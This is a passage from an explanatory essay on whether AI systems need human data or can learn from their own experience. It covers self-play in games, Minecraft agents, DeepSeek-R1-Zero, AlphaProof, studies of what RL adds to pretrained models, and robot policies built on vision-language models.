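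In a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people, two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. Starting from human play was not enough to achieve this. Earlier agents that first imitated people and then trained by ordinary self-play did better than DORA among human-like players, but they still drifted away from human conventions.

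### Minecraft: human videos and then no human data

Minecraft has no opponent to beat. Players dig up materials and make tools, and finding a diamond takes a long series of steps, starting with wood from a tree. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used online videos to teach an agent to play. The videos did not show which keys players pressed, so the researchers recorded about 2,000 hours of play along with the keys and mouse movements, and trained a network to infer the controls from the picture. They used this network to label 70,000 hours of online video, then trained the agent to imitate the players.

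The pretrained agent then trained with RL, receiving rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It found diamonds in about 20% of ten-minute games and made the pickaxe in 2.5%. An agent trained with the same rewards but random starting weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

Less than a year later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner et al., 2023) presented DreamerV3, which learned to collect diamonds without human recordings. DreamerV3 learns a world model from its own play and then practises inside the model's predictions. In each game, it got a reward of 1 the first time it reached each of 12 milestones. In the version published in *Nature* in 2025, every agent the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play.

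DreamerV3 had an easier task in some respects. It could make a tool with a single command and break blocks faster than normal, whereas OpenAI's agent had to move items around a menu with a mouse, as people do. The two results therefore don't show which approach is better, but they do show that one RL method's failure from random weights is weak evidence that a task needs human data. People also chose the intermediate rewards for both agents, so neither had to discover that wood is the first step towards a diamond.

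### When can a system do without human data?

Most of the systems that succeeded without human data met three conditions, and most of those that failed missed at least one. The system could practise in an environment that takes few resources to run and behaves exactly like the real task, it had a clear reward, and its success didn't depend on conventions that people happen to share.

| Task | Cheap, exact practice | Clear reward | Independent of human conventions | Result without human data |
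|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, shogi and Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Superhuman |
| Two-player Diplomacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Superhuman |
| Minecraft diamonds | Yes | Yes, with milestones chosen by people | Yes | Success, with simplified controls |
| StarCraft II | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Very weak in DeepMind's test |
| Seven-player Diplomacy | Yes | Yes | No | Poor play among human-like agents |
| Conversation in English | No | Rarely | No | No comparable success |

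StarCraft meets the conditions about as well as chess does, but better strategies are harder to find by small steps. In Go, a search can improve a single move and the network can learn from it, but a new StarCraft strategy may look worse until the agent has mastered thousands of actions.

In StarCraft and Minecraft, human data therefore helps a system find strategies that a better learner could find alone. DORA's way of exploring orders and DreamerV3's world model both made such help unnecessary. In seven-player Diplomacy, by contrast, human data provides information about people that self-play can't produce, however good the learner is.

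A system has to learn English from people. It could do so by talking to them, without any pretraining, but people are much slower and more expensive to practice with than a chess program. If the system needed as many ten-minute conversations as AlphaZero needed games of chess, they would add up to more than 800 years. A chatbot with a million conversations a day would get through them in six weeks, but few people would use a chatbot that couldn't talk yet. Cicero, a 2022 Meta program that negotiated in English in the full game of Diplomacy, used a pretrained language model.

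Conversation also lacks a clear reward. A user may thank a chatbot for bad medical advice, and the harm may not appear until months later.

Open-ended tasks vary in how much they resemble chess. Programming has something in common with it, because a computer can run code against a set of tests thousands of times and count how many tests it passes each time. But the tests cover only what somebody thought of testing, and whether other programmers can read the code depends on human conventions. Running a chain of shops is much less like chess. Nobody has an exact simulator of the customers, and it may take two years to learn whether opening a new branch was a good idea.

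DeepMind hoped to extend its methods to science. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, suggested protein folding, energy use and new materials as possible targets. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a breakthrough in predicting protein structures in 2020, but it learned from about 170,000 measured structures rather than self-play, because there was no fast, exact simulator to train in. This is a limitation of self-play, but it isn't an argument for imitating people, since the measurements record how proteins behave.

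A learned model like MuZero's, which Javed also wants, could help with the first condition. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that the need for exact rules had kept planning programs out of robotics and digital assistants. However, an agent must first collect the experience it needs to learn the model, and a robot may break real objects, such as cups, while doing so.

### Are language models an example of the lesson?

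Sutton told Sequoia Capital that LLMs are both a positive and a negative example of the Bitter Lesson. He considers them a positive example because developers can use an enormous amount of computation to train much more capable systems on data from the internet. He thinks they will become a negative example because the internet is finite and the world is far bigger, so systems that learn from experience will overtake them.

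Patel put the opposing view to Sutton, whose essay many people have used to justify building larger LLMs. They see pretraining as "the one scalable way we have found" to turn huge amounts of computation into knowledge of the world. Nobody writes grammar or facts into an LLM by hand, and pretraining works better as developers add computation and data.

Which side is right depends on what one compares LLMs with. Earlier language programs often used dictionaries and grammar rules that experts had written by hand, and LLMs overtook them as the essay describes. But an LLM contains more human knowledge than an agent that learns only from experience. AlphaGo was in both positions. In 2016 it was far ahead of Go programs that relied more on hand-written knowledge, and in 2017 it lost to a program that had seen no human games.

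Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake LLMs, but this is still a forecast. He told Patel that if it happens, it will be another instance of the bitter lesson. The example of Go supports his forecast most strongly for tasks that resemble Go.

Developers can also try to get past the limits of human text by training on synthetic data, which programs generate. Sutton called this "a big mistake". Javed asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big AI companies went on holiday. He gave the example of a drone that has to navigate by echoes, as a bat does. Human experts would have to work out what data to generate, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights could carry on without them. AlphaZero didn't need experts to supply data either, since it generated all its own games once it had the rules. An LLM trained on automatically checked problems is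 partly independent of human experts, because it produces its own attempts but needs a source of problems and a reliable way to check the answers.

Patel also argued that learning from experience could still start from an LLM, even if that learning takes up most future computation. The game results do little to support Sutton against this argument. In StarCraft, Minecraft and seven-player Diplomacy, agents that started from human play did better than otherwise similar agents that started from random weights. AlphaGo Master is the strongest example where starting from human play may have done harm, but its hand-designed features could equally have caused that harm.

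## Why does further learning go better from a pretrained model?

In StarCraft and Minecraft, agents that began by copying people learned far more from RL than agents that began with random weights. Pretrained language models have the same advantage for much the same reason. RL makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so a learner has to get some reward before RL can improve it, and a learner that starts with random weights may never get any.

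Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and a maths problem has a single correct answer that is ten tokens long. A model with random weights picks each token more or less blindly, so its chance of producing the answer is

(1/50,000)¹⁰ ≈ 1/10⁴⁷.

A computer that had made a billion attempts every second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10²⁷. A base model that gets a problem right 1% of the time needs about 100 attempts on average to solve it.

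### How much information is in a reward?

A pass-or-fail reward carries little information when success is rare. If a learner succeeds with probability *p*, each try provides on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

When a learner succeeds on 1% of tries, a pass gives it 6.6 bits of information. A fail gives only about 0.014 bits, because the learner should expect it. Since passes are so rare, the average is 0.08 bits per try.

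| Success rate | Average number of tries for one success | Bits per try |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.08 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.0015 |
| 1 in 10⁴⁷ | 10⁴⁷ | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

Text provides much more information. For a learner that considers all 50,000 tokens equally likely, each token provides 15.6 bits. Reading the ten-token answer would therefore provide 156 bits, as much as about 1,900 tries at a success rate of 1%. Andrej Karpathy was referring to this contrast when he told Patel in October 2025 that RL is like "sucking supervision through a straw".

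However, the number of bits in feedback doesn't measure how useful it is. A page of old football scores contains many bits but won't help anyone prove a theorem, while a single passing result on a hard problem may be just what a learner needs.

### What can a learner from scratch do about this?

A learner that starts from scratch can be rewarded for partial answers. If a checker rewarded each correct token in turn, a random guesser would need about 50,000 tries per token, or 500,000 for a ten-token answer, instead of 10⁴⁷. A curriculum that starts with very small problems and moves to harder ones, as Han and colleagues propose, also helps.

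Self-play provides a curriculum automatically. Even when two random players play Go, one of them wins, so each game provides about 1 bit of information from the start of training. As the program improves, so does its opponent, which keeps the success rate near 50%. This is a large part of why AlphaZero could learn without human games.

A learner can also create its own intermediate rewards. Patel asked Sutton how an agent could learn to build a start-up, which might pay off only after ten years. Sutton answered that the agent could use a value function, a learned prediction of long-term reward. When the agent signs its first big customer, the prediction goes up, and the increase immediately reinforces whatever led to the sale.

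Patel doubted that reward could provide enough information to learn everything a new employee has to pick up about the company and its clients. Sutton replied that reward is only a small part of what an agent learns from: "We learn from all the data." An agent that predicts the results of its actions gets feedback from everything it sees and hears. A robot that knocks over a glass of water learns something about water, even if nobody rewards or punishes it.

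This is a good reply, and it means the 0.08 bits are an argument against learning from rare rewards alone, but not against learning from scratch. Pretraining is also learning by prediction, and most of its advantage comes from what it predicts. The text includes solutions to problems that took people centuries to solve, whereas a robot could watch glasses for years without coming across a proof.

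The other remedies have limits too. Partial credit requires someone who can recognise partial progress, which is hard when the problem is unsolved. A value function can't predict rewards until the agent has received some. A pretrained model can also use all of these methods, and it starts with more successes to apply them to.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known demonstration of RL on a base model came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Zero by RL without first showing it any worked solutions by people, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones.

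R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded correct final answers, and gave a separate reward for laying out the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Leaving the format aside, each attempt earned 1 or 0, and the training algorithm then calculated

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If one attempt in 16 is right, its advantage is 3.9 and each failed attempt's is −0.26, so training makes the successful attempt much more likely and the failed ones slightly less likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens about 85% of the time when the success rate is 1%, and would happen practically every time if the rate were 1 in 10⁴⁷.

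The base model did much better than that. It started at 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students. At that success rate on a problem, 93% of groups would contain at least one correct attempt. After 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million attempts, the score had risen to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers.

During training, R1-Zero's solutions grew longer. It increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, and it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. It also mixed English with Chinese, and its reasoning was hard to read.

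DeepSeek therefore built a more polished model, R1, by first training the same base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. The score on following instructions rose from 46.6% to 71.7%, but the AIME score fell to 59.0%. Sutton would expect human examples to do this sort of harm, although Guo and colleagues blame the small size of the dataset. More RL raised the AIME score to 74.0%, and the final version of R1 scored 79.8%.

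R1-Zero started from a pretrained model, whereas AlphaZero, which its name recalls, learned from scratch. R1-Zero's base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues credit this data with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could pick out the good ones.

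### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, the DeepMind program that Silver and Sutton used as an example of learning from experience, combined a similar start with AlphaZero's search. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues explain how they trained it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025).

1. **Pretraining.** A network with 3 billion weights learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
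2. **Imitation.** The network then learned to copy about 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. **RL.** The program tried to prove or disprove millions of statements. Each step cost 1 point, so shorter proofs scored higher. A search tried out promising steps, Lean checked them, and the network learned from the results.

AlphaZero could skip the first two stages because a Go program can list the legal moves. A step in a Lean proof is a piece of text, such as "let p := minFac (n! + 1)", and a network with random weights would almost never write a valid step. Hubert and colleagues call pretraining "an essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller supply of formal proofs.

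A theorem prover also needs a supply of problems to practise on, whereas a Go program can start every game from the same empty board. The researchers used a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate about a million maths problems from ordinary language into 80 million formal statements. Even the mistranslated statements were useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them.

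When AlphaProof was given a very hard problem, it trained on many variants of that problem, such as simpler or more general versions, until it could solve the original. The variants form a curriculum for that one problem, giving AlphaProof successes to reinforce while it can't yet solve the original. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes on one chip per problem, 43.7% with 12 hours, and 58.3% with an average of 500 chip-days of this extra training.

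At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, though AlphaProof took two to three days on each of its problems. Gemini also helped, by suggesting hundreds of possible answers to each of the four problems that required one. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong suggestions and proved the right answer to three of the four.

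Later systems have gone far beyond these scores. Language models trained with RL reached gold-medal level at the IMO in 2025, and AI systems solved famous open problems in 2026. R1-Zero and AlphaProof are still useful examples because their developers described the training in detail.

### Does RL add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

RL could have improved R1-Zero by giving it new abilities or by making it use its existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) investigates which by letting models attempt each problem many times and measuring pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

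Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%. After RL, it solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 40% and the base model 5.5%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so it averages 96%, while the trained model averages 50%.

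Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this, because among the hardest problems that a base model solved on another test, 24 out of 25 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. They also found that the trained models' solutions were ones the base model was already likely to write. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, let a model solve more problems at any number of attempts.

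Whether a solution is "already in" the base model depends on how many attempts we allow. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually include the right answer, given an astronomical number of tries, but they reply that base models need only a realistic number, such as 128 or 1,024. Still, it isn't useful to say that a student knows the material if they get one answer right in 1,000 attempts, especially if nobody is there to pick out the right one. Raising that rate to 80% is a very large improvement, whether or not it counts as a new ability.

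The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a 2025 project called ProRL, which ran RL for much longer than usual. The extra training kept expanding what a model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, but the gains levelled off on other tasks.

### Why the experiments disagreed

Part of the answer is that ordinary RL wastes effort on problems the model can already solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, consider a problem that a model solves once in eight attempts. If the model's true success rate is 1/8, it has about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of failing 256 times in a row. More training on this problem can't improve its pass@256 score, but can make its answers less varied, so that it fails on other problems. In their experiment, most of the training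 raised the average single-attempt score on two hard tests by only 0.4 points, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Despite the overall fall, Chen and colleagues found that RL made solvable some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, though the trained model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they then trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

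That is possible because this version of RL reinforces successes and also penalises failures, and penalising one answer makes others more likely. Penalties can help a pretrained model because the right answer may be among a few thousand plausible ones. They barely help a network with random weights, because each penalty rules out only one string in 10⁴⁷.

These results come from models with about 7 billion weights, and the gains were modest. The researchers' final method clearly beat the base model's pass@256 on only one of four tests, the 2025 AIME, where the score rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30.

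How much RL helps also depends on the difficulty of the training problems. Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial base model was trained on, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on program-generated arithmetic word problems that took two to ten operations to solve. RL on problems of this length made the models more reliable but did not improve pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 even on problems with 15 to 20. Training directly on the longest problems worked less well because the models almost never solved them.

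Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the models saw a second setting during pretraining. For example, most of the problems might be about zoos and only a few about schools. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to extend the models' skills to it. When it made up 1%, RL worked even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two.

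The clearest evidence that RL can build something new is in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026; this Patel is not the podcaster). They pretrained a small network on random moves in a puzzle about strings of letters. One rule might let the network replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". Then they used RL to teach it to reduce a long string to a single letter. On hard puzzles, it didn't have room to write out every step.

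The base model solved none of the 32 hardest puzzles in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the network could solve puzzles of this difficulty within 16 attempts, because it had invented shortcuts. For instance, it learned to turn "bae" straight into "a", which combines the two rules above. Since the researchers knew all the rules, they could check that the shortcuts were valid.

RL could only build these shortcuts if the network had been pretrained on suitable data. When the pretraining data contained the same proportion of shortening moves but fewer in a row, the network never reliably learned the shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues got similar results when they used RL to train Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion weights, to simplify logic circuits. After RL, the model even used one kind of shortcut that the training had never required.

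The latest work hasn't settled the matter. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) reports that RL changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. This supports the sharpening view, but only for one kind of error. A model could represent errors the same way as before and still have learned to combine familiar steps in new ways.

On either view, RL depends heavily on what the learner can already do when RL begins. This favours pretraining, but not necessarily on human text, since computer programs generated both the word problems and the letter puzzles. An agent that learned the same basic skills from its own experience should be just as ready for RL, though it would first have to find a way to learn them.

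### Can a text predictor have prior knowledge?

Sutton thinks an LLM has no prior knowledge because it has no ground truth to test its guesses against. He also told Patel that a text predictor has no goal, and that it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

Patel suggested asking the model how a user might reply. Sutton agreed that the model would give a good answer, but said that it wouldn't change if the user replied differently. Patel objected that predicting the next token is a prediction about what will happen, and that training corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to that action.

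Patel and Sutton were describing a model at different stages. Patel is right about pretraining. The training data includes both sides of many conversations, so the model has to predict replies as well as remarks, and its weights change when it gets them wrong. Sutton is right that once developers have frozen the weights, an unexpected reply makes no lasting change to the model. But that is a reason to keep training the model while people use it, not to start with random weights.

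Sutton's point about goals follows the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton doesn't count predicting tokens as a goal because it has no effect on the world. Patel replied that the models with gold-medal scores at the IMO did seem to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton accepted this for mathematics but not for the physical world.

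Results in mathematics are strong evidence that a text predictor has prior knowledge. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time, but DeepSeek's base model was right 15.6% of the time before RL began. It gained this advantage by predicting text, without any reward for correct answers. Its tendencies then served as a prior for RL, in which rewards confirmed some of them and corrected others. A learner needs the ground truth to test its beliefs but not to form them, just as someone can form beliefs about which mushrooms are edible from books alone.

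Sutton also told Patel that LLMs are a poor way to do science because nobody knows what information they have already absorbed. A model that solves an Olympiad problem may have seen something very similar. This is a fair criticism of R1-Zero, but not of the experiments with word problems and letter puzzles, whose designers generated all the pretraining data. In both experiments, prediction alone prepared a network for RL, and RL failed when the data left out the necessary ingredients. However, both used worlds with exact rules, and their data contained none of the errors and lies found on the internet.

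There is less evidence about the physical world. The closest case so far is OpenAI's Minecraft agent, which had to act in a simulated world where each action affected what happened next. Its success depended on what it had first learned by imitation, so imitation can prepare an agent to act. But Minecraft is much simpler than the physical world, and the agent learned from videos rather than text.

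In an October 2025 response to the interview, Karpathy agreed with Sutton that LLMs are very different from animals. He called LLMs "ghosts", made by imitating what people have written instead of by living in the world. But he denied that animals learn from scratch, since a newborn zebra that moved its muscles at random, like an untrained RL agent, would not get far. He thought further training might make LLMs more like animals, or they might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds.

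The zebra would have the same problem as the model guessing ten tokens if it had to discover running by chance. A lion would eat it long before it first succeeded. So the comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks a serious learner shouldn't need a head start.

The comparison with evolution is a weaker reply to Sutton's point about ground truth. Evolution tested the zebra's reflexes against the world, since foals that couldn't run left no descendants. Sentences don't have to pass a comparable test to enter a training corpus, though some kinds of writing go through a similar process, because people tend to keep recipes that taste good and proofs that other mathematicians have checked. Advice on how to run a company gets much less testing, and popular advice can be wrong for decades. A base model learns to imitate all of this writing. RL with a proof checker can correct the bad proofs,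 but correcting the business advice would require a reward that may take years to arrive.

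## What does a language model contribute inside a larger system?

A pretrained language model can be one part of a system rather than the source of the starting weights for everything the system learns. The other parts might move a robot, store memories or check proofs. This separation makes the model's contribution easier to measure, because researchers can reset its weights, replace it with a weaker model or remove it.

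*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which Google researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with framed photos of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift, then told a robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. Swift did not appear in the robot's own training data.

### One request, three arrangements

One way to handle the request is to let the language model plan while other parts act. Google's PaLM-E, from March 2023, was a vision-language model, meaning it accepted images as well as text. Given a picture of the counter, such a planner might write "pick up the coke can" and then "move it to the photo on the right". A smaller network on the robot turned each command into movements. PaLM-E ran in a data centre because the robots lacked the computing power to run it.

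Google DeepMind's current planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, also tracks the progress of the work. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planner watches a video feed, calls other models as tools to carry out each step, and decides when to start the next. If the can slipped, the planner could order another attempt.

Another way is to turn the vision-language model into the robot's policy, the part that chooses each movement. Google's researchers did this in their 2023 system RT-2, dropping the small network and training the large model to output the movements directly. Given the request and a camera image, the model outputs a string such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The first number indicates whether to stop. The next three move the gripper, three more rotate it, and the last one opens or closes it. The arm moves a few inches, the model receives a new image,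 and the cycle repeats, perhaps dozens of times. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) called this kind of system a vision-language-action model in *RT-2*.

In the remaining arrangement, the language model proposes candidates and a separate program checks them. The model might write 50 short programs for moving the arm. A simulator would run them and measure how far each one leaves the can from the right photo, and the model would then try to improve the best programs. The can task didn't need this method, but AlphaEvolve, a 2025 DeepMind system, searches for algorithms in much the same way. A person or the language model would still have to identify which photo shows Taylor Swift.

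Real systems often combine these arrangements. For example, Gemini Robotics ER 2 produces plans that a vision-language-action model carries out, and both models are derived from language models.

### Planners with weaker models or none

An early planning system called SayCan shows how the parts share the work. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a robot a list of short skills. At each step, a language model estimated how likely each skill was to be the right next step, and a value function estimated how likely it was to succeed in the current situation. The robot then chose the skill with the highest

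P(right next step) × P(success).

Suppose the language model gives "pick up the can" 0.5 and "put down the can" 0.4. If the robot's hand is empty, the value function might give them 0.9 and 0. Multiplying gives scores of 0.45 and 0, so the robot picks up the can.

In a test kitchen, a robot using Google's PaLM model chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of requests. The figure fell to 70% with FLAN, a weaker language model, and to 67% with PaLM but without the value function, which estimates what the robot can do. The value function therefore helped about as much as the better language model. When the researchers removed the planner and gave whole requests to a controller that had learned only short commands, the controller completed none of them.

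The planner didn't improve the robot's skills. The robot completed 74% of the requests, so it failed at about one in eight of those it had a good plan for.

Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, relied even more on its language model. GPT-4 chose goals, wrote programs to reach them and judged whether they had worked. Voyager saved successful programs in a library, which served as its memory, and GPT-4's weights stayed frozen. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that Voyager obtained 5.7 times as many different items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did. When they replaced GPT-4's choice of goals with a random order, the number of items fell by 93%. GPT-4 had presumably read a great deal about Minecraft, including which tools a player should make first. Voyager also had ready-made commands for moving and digging, so its results are not evidence about whether a language model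 helps with those.

### Robots with and without pretraining

Robot policies are a stricter test because one network has to both interpret the request and control the arm. Three groups have each trained a network design twice on the same robot data, starting once from a pretrained vision-language model and once from random weights.

| Experiment | Test | Random weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
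| Brohan and colleagues, 5 billion weights | Real robots with new objects, backgrounds and rooms | 9% | 42% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, 3.8 billion weights | Simulated tasks completed in a row, out of 5, in a new scene | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StarVLA-α*, about 4 billion weights | LIBERO, simulated tabletop tasks | 77.5% | 97.8% |
| The same | RoboCasa-GR1, simulated household tasks for a humanoid | 28.8% | 57.3% |

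Pretraining helped in every case, but these comparisons probably exaggerate its value. A network with 5 billion weights is very large for the robot data available, so it is a poor choice for training from random weights. RT-1, an earlier Google policy with 35 million weights, did about half as well as the best versions of RT-2 in new situations. That is much better than the 9% the large network scored when trained from scratch, though RT-1 also used a pretrained model to encode its instructions.

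RT-2 was no better than RT-1 on tasks from its training data, but it was better at interpreting images and instructions. Brohan and colleagues tested it with requests that had no counterpart in the robot data, such as "move apple to 3" and the Spanish for "move the apple to the green glass". The best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1 on these requests. However, training on web data did not teach RT-2 new movements. It could pick up an object it had never handled before, but it could not learn to wipe a table from text without a demonstration.

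That is roughly what one would expect from Sutton's example of the child learning to say "Paris". It also supports Patel's view, because the robot didn't have to learn from experience who Taylor Swift is.

### Is it the language or the pictures?

Resetting a vision-language model removes what it learned from both pictures and text, so the table doesn't show how much language contributes. The Spanish request clearly requires language, but visual recognition may matter more for many other tasks.

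Zhang and colleagues compared nine pretrained models as starting points for robot policies. On one set of simulated tasks, the models that did best on ordinary questions about images also made the best policies, with a correlation of 0.84. On two other sets, the correlations were negative (−0.36 and −0.19). The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, made the best policy on one of those two.

Zhang and colleagues also froze parts of the models during robot training. Freezing the vision part of one model reduced the average number of tasks completed in a row from 3.9 to 2.9, while freezing the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, made almost no difference. They conclude that vision is the main bottleneck. Their experiment shows that the vision part has to change for robot control, but the word embeddings may still be essential even though they can stay frozen. The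 researchers also left the rest of the language network free to change.

In a further experiment, they first trained the vision part to help predict a real robot's movements. A policy that then kept this part frozen succeeded in 45.7% of trials, up from 27.6%. So the visual features useful for answering questions are not quite the ones a robot needs. For example, features that are enough to identify a mug may not show exactly where its handle begins.

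The choice of pretrained model can affect how well a policy performs. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, describes GroundingPI, an experiment that changed only the policy's pretrained model. A model trained for grounding, which means linking words to particular things in an image, performed best in every unfamiliar setting. Other policies start from video generators, and V-JEPA 2 moved cups using a vision encoder trained without text.

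Further pretraining on robot movements has had mixed results. In *CogACT2* (2026), it raised success rates by 35.0 and 19.1 percentage points on two tests of generalisation. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a robot that moves chess pieces, policies with and without it both had a 60% success rate. But the chess robot had 10,000 demonstrations of its task, and the researchers note that robot pretraining may matter more when there are fewer. Language and vision pretraining can't fully replace experience of movement, but many demonstrations of a single task may be able to replace robot pretraining for that task.

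### What the robots of 2026 do with language

The best evidence that language can help a robot combine skills comes from π0.7, a model the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. Most of its network is a vision-language model with 4 billion weights. An "action expert" with 860 million weights takes the vision-language model's internal activity as input and produces the robot's movements.

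Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes asking a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. With only that request, the robot completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then used several coached attempts, with no need for anyone to demonstrate the movements by remote control, to train a planner that gave the same kind of step-by-step instructions. With the planner, the robot could do the task without a person coaching it.

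The robot had some relevant experience. After a long search, the researchers found two recordings of a robot handling an air fryer's basket and some related data from another laboratory. So π0.7 recombined skills it already had, following instructions in words about which to use and in what order.

π0.7 also folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its folding data came from a much smaller robot. It succeeded as often as expert human operators who were trying the task on those arms for the first time. The language model probably contributed less to this result, because π0.7 had learned from many kinds of robots.

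DeepMind's July 2026 system uses a planner and an action model to control a humanoid's whole body. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a humanoid that walks to a table, picks up a watering can, carries it to some shelves and puts it in a green bin. She acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster.

### Proposing and checking

AlphaEvolve needs a starting program and a second program, the evaluator, that gives any candidate a score. It then repeats four steps.

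1. It selects some of the best programs so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. Google's Gemini models suggest changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. Promising programs go into a database, from which the next prompt draws.

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices (grids of numbers) with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system matched the best known answer on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on it on about 20%.

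In tests that removed parts of the system, results got worse when it used only a small language model, and also when it stopped feeding earlier programs back into the prompt. The evaluator is just as necessary, since without it the system couldn't tell a faster algorithm from a wrong one.

AlphaGeometry, a 2024 DeepMind program, can be tested without its language model. It is neurosymbolic, meaning it combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. A symbolic program first deduces everything it can from a geometry problem. If that doesn't produce a proof, the language model adds something to the diagram. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, it might add the midpoint of the third side. This splits the triangle into two matching halves, and the symbolic program can finish the proof.

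In 2024, AlphaGeometry's symbolic program solved 14 of 30 Olympiad problems alone, 18 with human-written rules for adding points, and 25 with a language model in place of those rules. In 2025, HAGeo solved 28 of the same problems with better rules and no neural network. AlphaGeometry's language model therefore helped it solve seven more problems than the 2024 rules did, but three fewer than HAGeo, so the measured value of a language model depends on the alternative it is compared with.

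AlphaGeometry's language model also learned from scratch in the sense used in the AGI debate. Its developers started with random weights and trained it on 100 million computer-generated proofs. It was a pretrained language model, but its language was geometry, and it had no human proofs to imitate. A larger system can therefore use a language model without depending on human text.

Some start-ups hope that adding symbolic reasoning to an LLM will lead to new scientific ideas. One of them, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million in March 2026. The publication Transformer reports that an engineer asked the company's platform for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary LLM, and got a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists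 had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades. The example therefore gives no reason to think the symbolic reasoning contributed anything, although it may do so on other problems.

### What is lost between the parts

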